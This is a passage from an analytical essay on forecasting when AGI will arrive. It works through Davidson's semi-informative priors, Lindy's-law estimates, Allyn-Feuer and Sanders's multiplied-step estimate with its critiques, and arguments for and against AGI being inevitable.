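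A field that grows at a steady rate goes through the same number of these trials every year. American research as a whole had grown by about 4.3% a year, and Davidson chose the first-trial probability so that a field growing at this rate would get the same result as before. But the number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year, so AI went through roughly two and a half times as many trials as a typical field. Sixteen years then count as 40 trials, and the 64 failed years as 160. With b at 299, the formula gives 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%, which is double the figure for calendar years. The extra failures do little to offset the extra chances because b is so large.

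The estimate rises further if a trial is defined as a 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. Davidson expected computing to become a hundred times cheaper between 2020 and 2036, and spending on the largest training run to rise from about $5 million to somewhere between $100 million and $100 billion, so many trials would occur in a short time. He also gave half the weight to a late start date, around the time when developers could first afford as much computing power as a human brain may use. On that view, we can learn very little from the failures of the 1960s, because nobody then had adequate machines. His central estimate by this method is 15%.

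For the overall figure, Davidson gave 30% of the weight to each type of trial and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduced the weight of any method that had made AGI by 2020 look likely, and arrived at about 8%. He got the bottom of his range, 1%, by using a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, ignoring computing power and assuming a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. He got the top, 18%, by using a first-trial probability of 1/100, a late start date and rapid growth in research and spending.

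All these figures start from 2020. Davidson also calculated the probability of AGI by 2036 if it had not arrived by 2025, and his central estimate fell to 4.6%. By his definition, AGI had not arrived by then. At the same annual rate, the probability over fifteen years would be about 6%.

### Getting below 5%

Davidson finds that the failure to build AGI so far can't justify a probability much below 5%. A forecaster who wants a lower figure must either hold that it was reasonable, when the field began, to expect AGI to take hundreds or thousands of years, or have direct evidence that it is still far away.

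The first option soon becomes extreme. For the formula to give 1% between 2026 and 2041, b has to be about 1,400. For 0.1%, it has to be about 15,000, so a person in 1956 would have had to expect a wait longer than the history of agriculture. Davidson thinks a first-trial probability below 1/3,000 would be difficult to defend, and 1/3,000 still gives 0.5%.

Premises 2 and 3 of the argument from unsolved problems offer the second option. Davidson's method deliberately ignores everything researchers have learned about AI. The forecaster might as well have gone into isolation in 1956 and received only annual figures for research and computing power, along with the news that AGI hadn't arrived. Davidson's calendar-year estimates would be the same even if the best AI program of 2026 couldn't play draughts. Evidence about what AI can and can't do should therefore change the estimate. Davidson accepts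 that such evidence could make the probability very low if it showed both how far away AGI is and how fast the field is approaching it.

A list of unsolved problems doesn't provide either measurement. Engineers could forecast the number of transistors on a chip by counting them each year and extending the trend, but nobody can measure how much of continual learning is left to solve.

The list might still rule out AGI in the next few years. If we treat as certain Bouchard's conclusion that AGI won't arrive by the end of 2032, there will have been 76 failed years by then, with nine left before the end of 2041. The formula gives a probability of AGI in those nine years of 2.3% with a first-trial probability of 1/300, and 4.9% with 1/100. A forecaster who accepts Bouchard's conclusion is therefore left with a few per cent for the whole window, and needs another argument to go lower.

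### Several goals that must all be met

The other argument might be that AGI consists of several achievements rather than one. Davidson modelled this by giving each achievement its own first-trial probability and record of failure, then multiplying the resulting probabilities.

Assuming that AGI requires several goals instead of one makes little difference if the forecaster doesn't know how many researchers have already met. Davidson kept the chance of AGI in the first hundred years at 25% and compared different numbers of goals. The probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% with one goal to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. It rose because nobody could have met a hundred goals in the first few years, so more of the 25% falls in later decades, and the forecaster can't rule out that only one goal was left by 2020.

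The result is very different if several goals are known to be unmet after 64 years of work on each. Davidson gave each goal Laplace's generous starting probability of 50%.

| Goals still unmet in 2020 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Chance of AGI by 2120 | 61% | 37% | 22% | 14% | 8% |

The same method gives a probability of about 0.003% that six unmet goals will all be met between 2026 and 2041. This appears to be the low estimate Bouchard needs, but it assumes that the goals are independent, so that solving one is no evidence of how difficult the rest are. Davidson warns that this is a strong assumption. If researchers had met 997 out of 1,000 goals, the model would still give the last three the same probability as if there had been no other goals.

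Bouchard's six problems overlap, so they are probably not independent. If one discovery would solve all six, the probability goes back to Laplace's 17%. Someone who thinks a single shared obstacle and six unrelated ones are equally likely should estimate about 9%. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one is conditional on the earlier successes. This matters even more for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's list, which has more steps.

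### Objections to the first trial

One reader of the LessWrong version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* rejected its starting point, the probability that the first trial succeeds, as "useless" rather than semi-informative. The reader saw no clear-cut "first trial", no sensible probability for one, and no reason why it should determine the success of all later trials.

Part of this complaint has an answer, because the first-trial probability can be restated as the number of years until the odds of success are even. That number is still a matter of opinion, but people can discuss it without guessing what researchers might have achieved by the end of 1956. The objection to the link between early and late trials is stronger. A constant chance of success makes AGI more likely to first arrive in 1957 than in any later year, which is absurd for a project that builds on earlier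 work.

Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, two of the academics who reviewed Davidson's report, also questioned the series of identical trials. Davidson replied that the unrealistic early years hardly affect the later ones. In his simulations, after about fifty years, a model in which researchers must complete steps in order gave annual chances within a factor of two of the simple model's. He expects other reasonable models to give similar results, though he admits his argument isn't conclusive. A twofold error would matter in choosing between 4% and 8%, but it wouldn't affect the case for one in a thousand.

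Another reviewer objected to using a single probability. You would give heads a 50% chance whether you knew a coin was fair or knew nothing about it, but you should be much less willing to bet heavily on the unknown coin. The reviewer wanted a set of probabilities with a weight on each, and more allowance for unforeseen developments, such as a government hostile to AI research. Davidson agreed that he had probably left out such unknowns and that his result was only one perspective.

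The economist Robin Hanson began his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by saying that in an ideal mathematical paper, a reader who trusts the calculations can find all the assumptions at the beginning, while in others the reader has to dig for them. The formula for AGI is short enough to check in a minute, but the reasons for choosing 1/300 take up four supplementary documents.

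Sempere suspected that Davidson had counted the same evidence twice. We call AGI highly ambitious partly because decades of work have failed to produce it, so a low first-trial probability may already reflect those failures. Davidson answered that a machine able to do nearly all human work would have looked ambitious in 1956 too, but he accepted that hindsight might have influenced him, in which case his range is too low.

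### Lindy's law and the next paradigm

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander counted from a much later date. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he addressed people who think that LLMs can't become AGI and conclude that AGI is too distant to worry about. He granted, for the sake of argument, that AGI needs a new paradigm, and asked how long one might take.

He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The rule assumes that we are looking at a random moment in the wait, so we are as likely to be in the first half as in the second. If p years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of another within t years is t/(t + p). This is Davidson's formula with b set to zero, which means the forecaster estimates the length of the wait only from the time already spent.

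Nine years have passed since the transformer appeared in 2017. Lindy's law therefore gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 63% chance within fifteen. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010. Counting sixteen years from then, the same rule gives a 25% chance within about five years and a 48% chance within fifteen. He concludes that even people who want a new paradigm should take seriously the possibility of one in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

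Alexander thinks the real wait will be shorter than the law implies. Fields usually attract more researchers as they age, which tends to keep the time between advances roughly constant, even though the easiest discoveries may already have been made. AI has gained researchers at an unprecedented rate, and AI systems are beginning to work as researchers too.

Alexander's own list of landmarks is a useful test of Lindy's law. After the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network that he dates to 1967, the next entry is deep learning in 2010. In 1976, nine years after the perceptron, the law would have implied the same 63% chance of a comparable advance within fifteen years, but the next one took another 34 years. In 2018, a year after the transformer, it would have implied even odds of another paradigm within twelve months. Davidson makes the same criticism using the example of a building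 that has stood for a month. Nobody expects it to last only one more month, because we know how long buildings usually stand.

The choice of landmark also has a large effect. Alexander's list includes the training on human feedback that produced chatbots in 2022 and the step-by-step reasoning of 2024. Counting from 2024 gives an 88% chance of another such advance within fifteen years, while counting from 1967 gives 20%. These figures partly measure different things, since a small advance should come sooner than a large one. But a forecaster who doesn't know what AGI requires doesn't know which landmark to use, and can correctly calculate 4% with Davidson's formula or 63% with Alexander's.

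The two figures also refer to different events. Davidson's is the probability of AGI, and Alexander's is the probability of a new paradigm, which might be useful but fall short of AGI. Neither deep learning, after sixteen years, nor the transformer, after nine, has yet produced AGI. Alexander answers the objection that development takes too long by arguing that the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went mostly on scaling up, and that companies could now give a promising method enormous computing power at once. That would shorten the delay, but it wouldn't produce AGI if the method itself were inadequate.

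The calculation can include both problems. Suppose a new paradigm needs seven years of development, as in the slower of the earlier examples. Researchers then have eight years to find it, and their chance of doing so is 47% counting from the transformer or 33% counting from deep learning. If the next paradigm has a one in four chance of being enough for AGI, the probability of AGI by the end of 2041 is 12% or 8%, respectively. Counting from the transformer, this probability falls below 1% only if the next paradigm has less than about a one in fifty chance of being enough. These estimates leave out any chance that LLMs or a second new paradigm will succeed.

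## Multiplying the probabilities of many required steps

Even if a new paradigm were good enough for AGI, companies would still have to run it cheaply, train it for most jobs, and make enough chips and robots for it to do them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the probability of meeting each requirement and of avoiding several events that might interrupt the work. They multiplied these probabilities to get a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043.

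### Ten steps to 0.4%

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first times the conditional probability of the second, which is its probability if the first happens. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a friend will visit this weekend, and an 80% chance that you will go to the seaside if she does. The chance that she visits and you go to the seaside is 50% × 80% = 40%, however likely you are to go without her.

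Each probability below assumes that the steps above it have succeeded.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grow enough | 46% | 1.1% |
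| Human regulation causes no fatal delay | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself causes no fatal delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War causes no fatal delay | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics cause no fatal delay | 90% | 0.4% |
| Economic depression causes no fatal delay | 95% | 0.4% |

A delay is fatal if it pushes transformative AGI past the deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 40% chance of a severe conflict, most probably over Taiwan, and a 75% chance that such a conflict would cause a fatal delay. That leaves a 70% chance of avoiding a fatal delay from war. AI itself could also cause a delay, in the unusual case that an early AGI warns people that going further would be dangerous and they listen.

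The learning and cost steps do most to lower the total. If both were certain, the answer would be about 6%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders both worked in AI, Sanders at OpenAI, and they expected "stunning advancements" in the field within twenty years. Using the same method, they put the probability of transformative AGI by 2100 at 41%. For that estimate they dropped the learning step, because there would be time to train an AGI as slowly as a person learns, and raised the probability of low running costs to 75%. Sanders also gave a reader a quick guess of 3% for 2053.

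### Running an AGI for $25 an hour

The 16% starts from an estimate of how much computing the human brain does. Cotra had earlier put it at 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second, by counting the brain's connections and how often each one fires. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied this by about 1,000, because researchers had needed a network of about 1,000 artificial neurons to imitate one real neuron. A neuron can fire about 100 times a second, and they multiplied by another 100 to count the processing that determines whether it fires each time, which gave 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second.

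The best AI chip of 2023, Nvidia's H100, could do about 10^15 useful operations a second and cost perhaps $2.50 an hour to use at scale. Matching the brain would therefore take 100,000 to a million chips and cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. To compete with people, an AGI would have to be about 100,000 times cheaper.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected better chips to provide a factor of 10 to 100. The rest would have to come from an AGI that needed much less computing than a brain. They had little idea how much it would need, so they assigned a 10% chance to each of ten levels, spaced a factor of ten apart. Only the lowest four could realistically become cheap enough.

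| Operations a second an AGI needs | Improvement in chips required | Chance of that improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 or fewer | 10 times | 98% |
| 10^17 | 100 times | 48% |
| 10^18 | 1,000 times | 8% |
| 10^19 | 10,000 times | 2% |

Adding the four chances and dividing by ten gives 16%. The levels are so coarse that several combinations come to exactly $25 an hour, and the published figure counts these as failures. Counting them as successes would raise the step's probability to 26% and the final answer to about 0.6%.

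Critics thought the estimate of the brain's computing was far too high. Cars that could drive themselves in 2023 used roughly 10^14 operations a second, while on this estimate even 1% of the brain would use at least 10^18. Sanders called this an excellent argument but pointed out that the cars were much worse than people on unfamiliar roads and in rare situations, where the extra computing might be needed. He also said he could easily be persuaded to lower the estimate a little. In his view, making it 10 to 100 times smaller would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%. The final answer would still be below 1%.

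### Learning faster than people do

The 40% for learning is a judgement, with no calculation behind it. People learn skilled work mostly by trial and error. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave the example of an AI chef learning to make soufflés. If it has to adjust its technique after each one, a faster computer won't help it make a hundred soufflés any sooner. They thought a person needs 20 to 30 years of such learning to do complex work, and they expected suitable hardware only shortly before 2043. An AGI that learned at human speed would therefore miss the deadline by decades.

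They saw three ways around this: realistic simulations, huge collections of recordings of people at work, and many machines practising at once and sharing what they learned. They thought success was unlikely because there are so many kinds of job and few are as easy to simulate as a board game.

One critic replied that developers already train AI on thousands of attempts in parallel. Much office and research work can also run faster than real time. An AI working at ten times human speed would gain twenty years' experience in two years.

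Sanders agreed with most of this but thought the need for real-world feedback would often slow learning. Companies had spent billions of dollars on fleets of cars and human supervisors, and their software still took longer to learn to drive than a teenager does. He also struggled to see how an AI could become an excellent swimming teacher by making thousands of mistakes with children. These are reasonable doubts about some jobs, but they don't explain why the figure should be 40% instead of 70%, and Sanders said he was open to raising it.

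### Counting a difficulty twice

When a critic asked what the 60% for algorithms meant, Sanders said it was the chance of having methods that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing power. By that definition, methods that pass the first step already meet some of the requirements of the learning and cost steps.

The evidence overlaps too. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the slow progress of driverless cars as evidence both that an essential algorithm was missing and that learning from the real world is slow. They also thought that computers were far less powerful than brains. The critic noted that any one of these three problems would be enough to explain why the cars weren't ready.

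The steps are different, since twenty years could be a realistic time to train an AGI but too long to meet the deadline, and an AGI might run on existing hardware that costs $1,000 an hour. But anyone who assumes that the first step has succeeded, in Sanders's sense, should probably give the next two probabilities higher than 40% and 16%, respectively.

The probability for war has a similar problem. It relies heavily on Taiwan, which made 92% of the world's most advanced chips in 2019. But by that point in the list, chip production is assumed to have grown enormously, and much of it might be elsewhere. Sanders called this a great criticism and accepted that the figure might be tied too closely to where factories are now. Correcting it would make little difference, because removing all five kinds of delay raises the overall probability only to 1.1%.

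### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls a more general mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". A person divides an event into many stages, gives each a probability that sounds fair, and multiplies them to get a tiny number. This can make almost anything look improbable, including things that have already happened. Ordinary caution is enough to cause the mistake, since marking ten practically certain steps down to 90% each gives a product of about 35%.

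Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discussed a 2015 forecast in which the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver reasoned that Trump had to survive six stages, with about a 50% chance at each. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably much stronger than he first appeared, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%.

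Suppose each of six research problems has a 50% chance of being solved in time. If they are independent, the chance of solving all six is 0.5^6, or about 1.6%.

Suppose we don't know whether AI research is in a fast world, where each problem has a 90% chance of being solved, or a slow one, where each has a 10% chance. If the two worlds are equally likely, each problem still has a 50% chance. But the chance of solving all six is half of 0.9^6 plus half of 0.1^6, which is about 27%.

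Multiplication still works here if each probability is conditional on the earlier problems having been solved. The first problem has a 50% chance of being solved. Solving it makes the fast world much more likely, so the second has an 82% chance, the third 89%, and the remaining three about 90% each. Multiplying the six probabilities gives 27%.

Correlation also raises the chance of solving none of the problems, in this example from 1.6% to 27%. A forecaster who is unsure whether progress will be fast or slow should therefore put more probability on solving all of the problems and on solving none, and can't justify a tiny chance of solving them all by multiplying 50% by itself.

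Allyn-Feuer and Sanders handled one correlation this way. They put the chance of making enough chips at 51% and the chance of building enough power stations at 57%, which would multiply to 29%. But an AGI that needs few chips also needs little electricity, so they worked out the joint chance at each level of need and averaged the results, which gave 46%. They did not do the same for the whole list, although better algorithms could make an AGI quicker to train, cheaper to run and better at controlling a robot.

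They defend the method by arguing that intuition makes the opposite mistake. Someone asked about AGI by 2043 may think about how clever the software will be and forget that chip factories take three to five years to build. Listing the steps makes such things harder to overlook. Online shops also estimate their sales by multiplying the shares of visitors who continue from each stage of a purchase to the next, and this works fairly well. But shops can measure those shares from past visits, and no such data exist for steps like AGI becoming cheap once it has been invented.

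Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also offered the 41% estimate for 2100 as evidence that their method doesn't always produce small numbers. This shows that the method gives a high answer when the inputs are high, but not that the inputs for 2043 are right.

### Other routes and lucky breaks

Multiplying the probabilities also gives too low a total if some of the listed steps aren't required. Suppose there is a 10% chance that researchers find a separate route to AGI that makes all six problems irrelevant. If that chance is independent of the rest, the total rises from 1.6% to 11% in the first version of the example, and from 27% to 34% in the second. A single alternative matters more when the product is smaller. Files that partly replace continual learning are a modest example.

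Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had worded their steps broadly enough to cover any algorithm. Their only strong technical assumption was that AGI would run on ordinary silicon chips, and they put the chance of a better kind of computer arriving in time at about 0.3%. This reply deals with unknown algorithms reasonably well.

It doesn't consider that great success at one step could make up for failure at another. A student can get an above-average total over five exams without beating the average on each one. If she has a 50% chance of beating the average on each exam, her chance of beating it on all five is only 3%, but her chance of an above-average total may still be about 50%. Similarly, a very capable AI might manage with clumsy robots, and a very efficient one might need few new factories.

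The list of interruptions is also one-sided, since it includes only shocks that slow AI down. A critic suggested three that could speed it up: an international race to build AGI, an economic boom that pours money into it, and an expensive early AGI that makes the missing breakthroughs. If each has a 5% chance of bringing transformative AGI before the deadline, the total probability rises from 0.4% to about 14%. Even at 1% each, it rises to about 3%.

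The critic conceded that a bad shock can more easily ruin a narrow success than a good shock can rescue a project decades behind. Sanders accepted that including such shocks was reasonable and would produce much higher estimates. This is the most damaging objection to the 0.4%, because an estimate that small is reliable only if every route it omits is even less likely.

### Robots and help from early AI

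The 60% for robots comes from a rough calculation. If a robot lasts 20,000 hours and can cost at most $10 an hour, its price can't exceed $200,000. Doing a tenth of the world's work might take 40 million new robots a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought the price was realistic but noted that no manufacturer was close to making that many.

Several readers said that AGI could hire people to do physical work. Sanders answered that it would be odd to call all human work automated if the chief executive were an AI and everyone else still had to go to work. He is right about his own definition, but other definitions don't require robots, and some don't require low costs or mass production either.

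| Steps removed | Probability by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Robots | 0.7% |
| Robots and mass production | 1.4% |
| Robots, mass production and the cost limit | 9% |
| All of these and faster learning | 23% |

Davidson's definition includes a cost limit but doesn't require robots or mass production, so on these figures the probability of meeting it by 2043 is 1.4%. Without the cost limit, the probability is 9%, which is too high to justify dismissing AGI by that date.

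Early AI might also help with the later steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for some of this but expected it to be gradual. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that powered them, and computers helped engineers design better chips, yet neither caused a sudden jump in growth. They argued that research is limited more by money than by a shortage of clever people. Millions of capable people don't work on AI, and an AGI that cost as much as a person would only add to their number.

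One critic thought that AI able to automate research would quickly improve algorithms, robots and chips together. He and Sanders agreed that they probably disagreed most about the speed of this feedback. If the feedback is fast, most of the steps become likely together, as in the fast world of the example.

### The steps in December 2026

Three years of progress have made some of the technical probabilities look too low. Frieder's puzzle-solving system needed only four modest graphics chips, while matching the brain's estimated computation would take 100,000 or more. Solving puzzles is a small part of what a person can do, but the result fits the lowest level in the cost table much better than the middle ones. If that level were certain, the probability of the cost step would rise from 16% to 98%, and the final probability would rise to 2.4%.

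The evidence on learning is more mixed. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that AI can learn some new tasks very quickly, but the strongest doubts about learning concerned work like teaching children to swim. Driverless taxis weaken the claim that an essential algorithm for driving was missing, but they didn't learn to drive quickly.

Production of AI chips has grown fast. If AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, it more than triples each year. Even after allowing for better designs, the number of chips is probably more than doubling each year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave only a 5% chance to growth of 85% a year, but their estimate was for growth sustained over fifteen years. In 2023 Nvidia used perhaps 0.5% of the world's most advanced chip production, so its share could grow roughly a hundredfold by taking capacity from phones and laptops. Doubling every year would use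 up that capacity by about 2030, and further growth would then depend on new factories and power stations.

There is less reason to raise the figure for robots, because the robot arms in Meta's 2025 experiments were far from reliable enough for a warehouse. It is also hard to give a better figure for regulation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders predicted that governments would face more pressure to act as AGI approached, and by November 2026 calls for a slowdown had appeared in an Associated Press headline.

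The expectation that AI would help only gradually now looks doubtful for software. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic is the kind of feedback that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered unlikely before transformative AGI. But it does much less to speed up work on a power station that takes four years to build.

Someone who raised the learning, cost and chip steps to 70% each on this evidence, and left the other seven unchanged, would get 4.7% for transformative AGI by 2043. Dropping the requirement for robots would raise the figure to 7.8%. Neither figure includes the lucky breaks that Sanders agreed he had left out.

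## Whether continued scientific progress makes AGI inevitable

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought transformative AGI far more likely by 2100 than by 2043. Many people would go further and call AGI inevitable, however long it takes. People can argue for inevitability without estimating missing ideas, chips or robots.

- The human brain is a physical object with general intelligence, so general intelligence is physically possible.
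- People can engineer anything that is physically possible if they know enough.
- Knowledge keeps growing unless research stops.
- Unless research stops, therefore, people will eventually build AGI.

The claim that AGI will eventually arrive if science keeps progressing is a natural reply to anyone who gives AGI a tiny probability. Its strength depends on what "eventually" means and on conditions that the claim leaves out.

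### Bostrom, Chalmers and Harris

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) described the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Under this conjecture, funding one field instead of another may change when a capability arrives, but not whether it does. As tools and understanding improve, a neglected technology may come to need very little effort to develop, or people may reach the same capability by another route.

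Bostrom notes that the conjecture could be false in two ways. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research in general continued. Someone could also accept the conjecture but think research will stop too early.

David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, applied similar reasoning to AI. He argued that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person "before long, absent defeaters", where "before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops people from building AI once they are able to, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or active prevention. Chalmers didn't count every obstacle as a defeater, because it would be almost trivial to say that AI will arrive unless something prevents it. He therefore had to show that people will become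 able to build it, and he offered two arguments.

One argument for inevitability is that if the brain is a machine, and people will one day be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour (emulation), they will be able to make AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to do it much faster.

The evolutionary argument is better evidence that AGI is possible than that it is near. In the debate with Demski, TsviBT described evolution as an extremely rich search that tested each design by how well a mind could grow from it. AI researchers can plan their experiments, but they can run far fewer than evolution did. Chalmers also allows that evolution may have needed enormous luck. We can't infer how much from our own existence, because we could only find ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved,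 however unlikely that was.

The neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris gave the popular version of this argument in his 2016 TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* Harris assumes that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, and that people will keep improving their machines. He also assumes that humans are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence, which matters for superhuman AI but not for AGI. He says that the rate of progress doesn't matter, because any progress will get us there if we keep going.

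Mathematically, progress can continue forever without reaching AGI. Suppose one generation of machines is 10% better than the last, the next is 5% better, the one after that 2.5%, and so on. Every generation improves on the last, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the machines at the start. Chalmers uses the same shrinking percentages to explain how AI that improves itself might run into diminishing returns. Endless progress leads to AGI only if the improvements don't shrink too quickly, or if new methods replace those running out.

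Harris was mainly arguing that people should worry about superhuman AI now. He called it a non sequitur to reply that such AI is 50 or 100 years away, since nobody knows how long making it safe will take. His argument doesn't depend on when superhuman AI will arrive, so it can't be used to estimate the probability of AGI by 2041.

### Arguments that machines can't match people

Some critics deny that a machine could ever do what the brain does. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks human thought relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers might then build a machine that uses the same processes, since AGI doesn't have to be an ordinary computer. The philosopher John Searle argued that a program could behave exactly like a person without understanding anything. But forecasters mostly define AGI by what a system can do, so such a program would qualify.

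Chalmers takes more seriously the possibility that something non-physical that nobody can reproduce affects the brain. He sees little evidence for this but doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith raise a different objection in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They regard the brain as a complex system whose parts keep changing how they interact. In their view, nobody can write equations that capture such a system's behaviour, and examples of its past behaviour are an unreliable guide because it keeps producing new kinds of situation. A computer can run only mathematical models, so they conclude that no computer will ever match a human mind.

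Landgrebe and Smith are probably right that nobody will be able to predict what a particular person will say a year from now, but AGI doesn't require that. A weather model can't predict whether it will rain in London on a given day next spring, but it can produce realistic storms. An LLM disproved the unit distance conjecture without anyone having a mathematical model of a mathematician's brain. New situations are difficult for a system that learns from old data, but people also learn from the past and usually cope.

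More recently, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proved that if an AI system never makes mistakes and people trust it not to, there are problems that humans can solve and it can't, so it falls short of human-level reasoning. Like Gödel's and Turing's results on the limits of mathematics and computing, this concerns the worst case. It doesn't rule out an AGI that sometimes makes mistakes, as human experts do.

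### A proof that learning to be human-like is intractable

One can also accept that AGI could exist but deny that anyone can find it in a realistic amount of time. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have proved such a limit for AI that learns from human behaviour.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has to find a program that behaves like a person. Ingenia works from examples, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. They make the task as easy as they can. The examples contain no errors, Ingenia may use any method that anyone ever invents, and a suitable program is certain to exist.

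The program doesn't even have to be good. Ingenia needs only a reasonable chance of finding one that does slightly better than random guessing. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of those a person might show in situation s. A random guess is then human-like with probability |B_s|/|B|, and Ingenia's program A must satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here n is the amount of information needed to describe a situation, and ε(n) is the margin over guessing. The margin may shrink as situations become more complicated, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed number d.

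Van Rooij and colleagues argue that this task is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30. At a billion billion steps a second, a computer would take about 40,000 years to finish the second.

The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1. You are guaranteed that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and you have to work out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that the puzzle is intractable.

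Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. You could give it the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, then test the resulting program on new strings. If the program beat a coin toss, you would know a perfect program existed. If enough attempts failed, you could be nearly certain that none did. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so Ingenia can't have such a method.

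Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. If they were right, even Bouchard's probabilities might be too high.

But *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the proof. The labels in the puzzle can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate, including patterns as hard to learn as a secret code. Computer scientists have known in broad terms since the 1980s that no fast method can learn every such pattern. The proof doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the patterns that can't be learned, and human behaviour is much more orderly, since chess players, for instance, make legal moves.

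Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would imply that a computer can't learn to recognise labelled photographs, although AlexNet learned to do so in 2012. It would even imply that a computer can't learn to tell dark pictures from light ones.

Children also learn to talk from examples of human behaviour. They can do this because they are born with brains good at picking up the right kinds of pattern. Machine-learning researchers call a preference for certain patterns an inductive bias. Guerzhoy argues that a successful proof would probably have to deal with the possibility that some learning method has a suitable bias. It would also need an exact mathematical definition of human-like behaviour.

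He considers whether the proof might work for a narrower set of behaviours. People can follow algorithms, and the results of some algorithms are practically impossible to predict from examples. But people usually do long calculations on paper, and if the examples included these written steps, the pattern might be much easier to learn.

Existing LLMs also seem to meet the proof's very low standard. A random guess from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would match a human writer's next token about once in 100,000 attempts, and LLMs do far better. Van Rooij and colleagues maintain that AI looks human-like only in tests that aren't rigorous enough. They are also right that the theorem is about how difficulty grows with the size of the situation, so success at one size doesn't contradict it. But they had predicted that AI would fail to match human behaviour even approximately, which is hard to reconcile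 with how well LLMs predict text.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that AGI is achievable, and perhaps nobody will ever find the right inductive bias. Van Rooij and colleagues also argue, independently of their theorem, that nobody can call a search certain to succeed without a method guaranteed to find its target in a realistic time. This is a fair objection to the word "inevitable". The standard is stricter than the one people normally use for confident predictions, but no one has such a method for AGI.

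### Whether progress could stop at human level

Demski argued that it would be an odd coincidence if AI progress stopped around human level. By his rough comparison, GPT-1 (2018) wrote like an elementary-school pupil, GPT-3 (2020) like a high-school student, and GPT-4 (2023) like an undergraduate in every subject. By 2024, Claude 3 Opus had reached the level of a graduate student. If this trend continued, AI would soon be better than the best human experts.

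TsviBT replied that progress might well stop there, because people produced almost all of the training data. Demski agreed that this defeated his argument as stated.

He still expected progress to continue, partly because newer training methods reward correct answers instead of imitation. He also thought AI could get more out of what people already know. An AI might combine facts from different fields to reach new conclusions, or work out general rules that appear nowhere in its training data. In one experiment he cited, researchers trained LLMs on the inputs and outputs of an unknown computer function, and the models could sometimes write the code for it.

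The mathematical results of 2026 largely show that human data doesn't limit LLMs in mathematics, since an LLM can't have copied the disproof of a conjecture that had been open for 80 years. Human data may still limit AI in fields where a computer can't check the answers. In that case, LLMs could be superhuman at proofs and never become AGI. But the inevitability argument doesn't depend on LLMs. If learning from human data has a ceiling, researchers can look for a method without one, though the search might take decades.

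### Whether research will continue

Harris thinks only the destruction of civilisation could permanently stop people from improving their machines. He says "there's no brake to pull". Chalmers's defeaters are broader, because they include a decision not to build AGI.

How much each threat matters depends on the period considered. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance each year that civilisation will collapse for good. The risk is only 1.5% over fifteen years, but it rises to 26% over 300 years, which is too high to call AGI inevitable.

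If Bostrom is right, a slump in AI investment would make little difference to whether AGI ever arrives, because later researchers could resume the work with better tools. But a slump from 2028 to 2038 would take up most of the time before the end of 2041, making AGI by then less likely.

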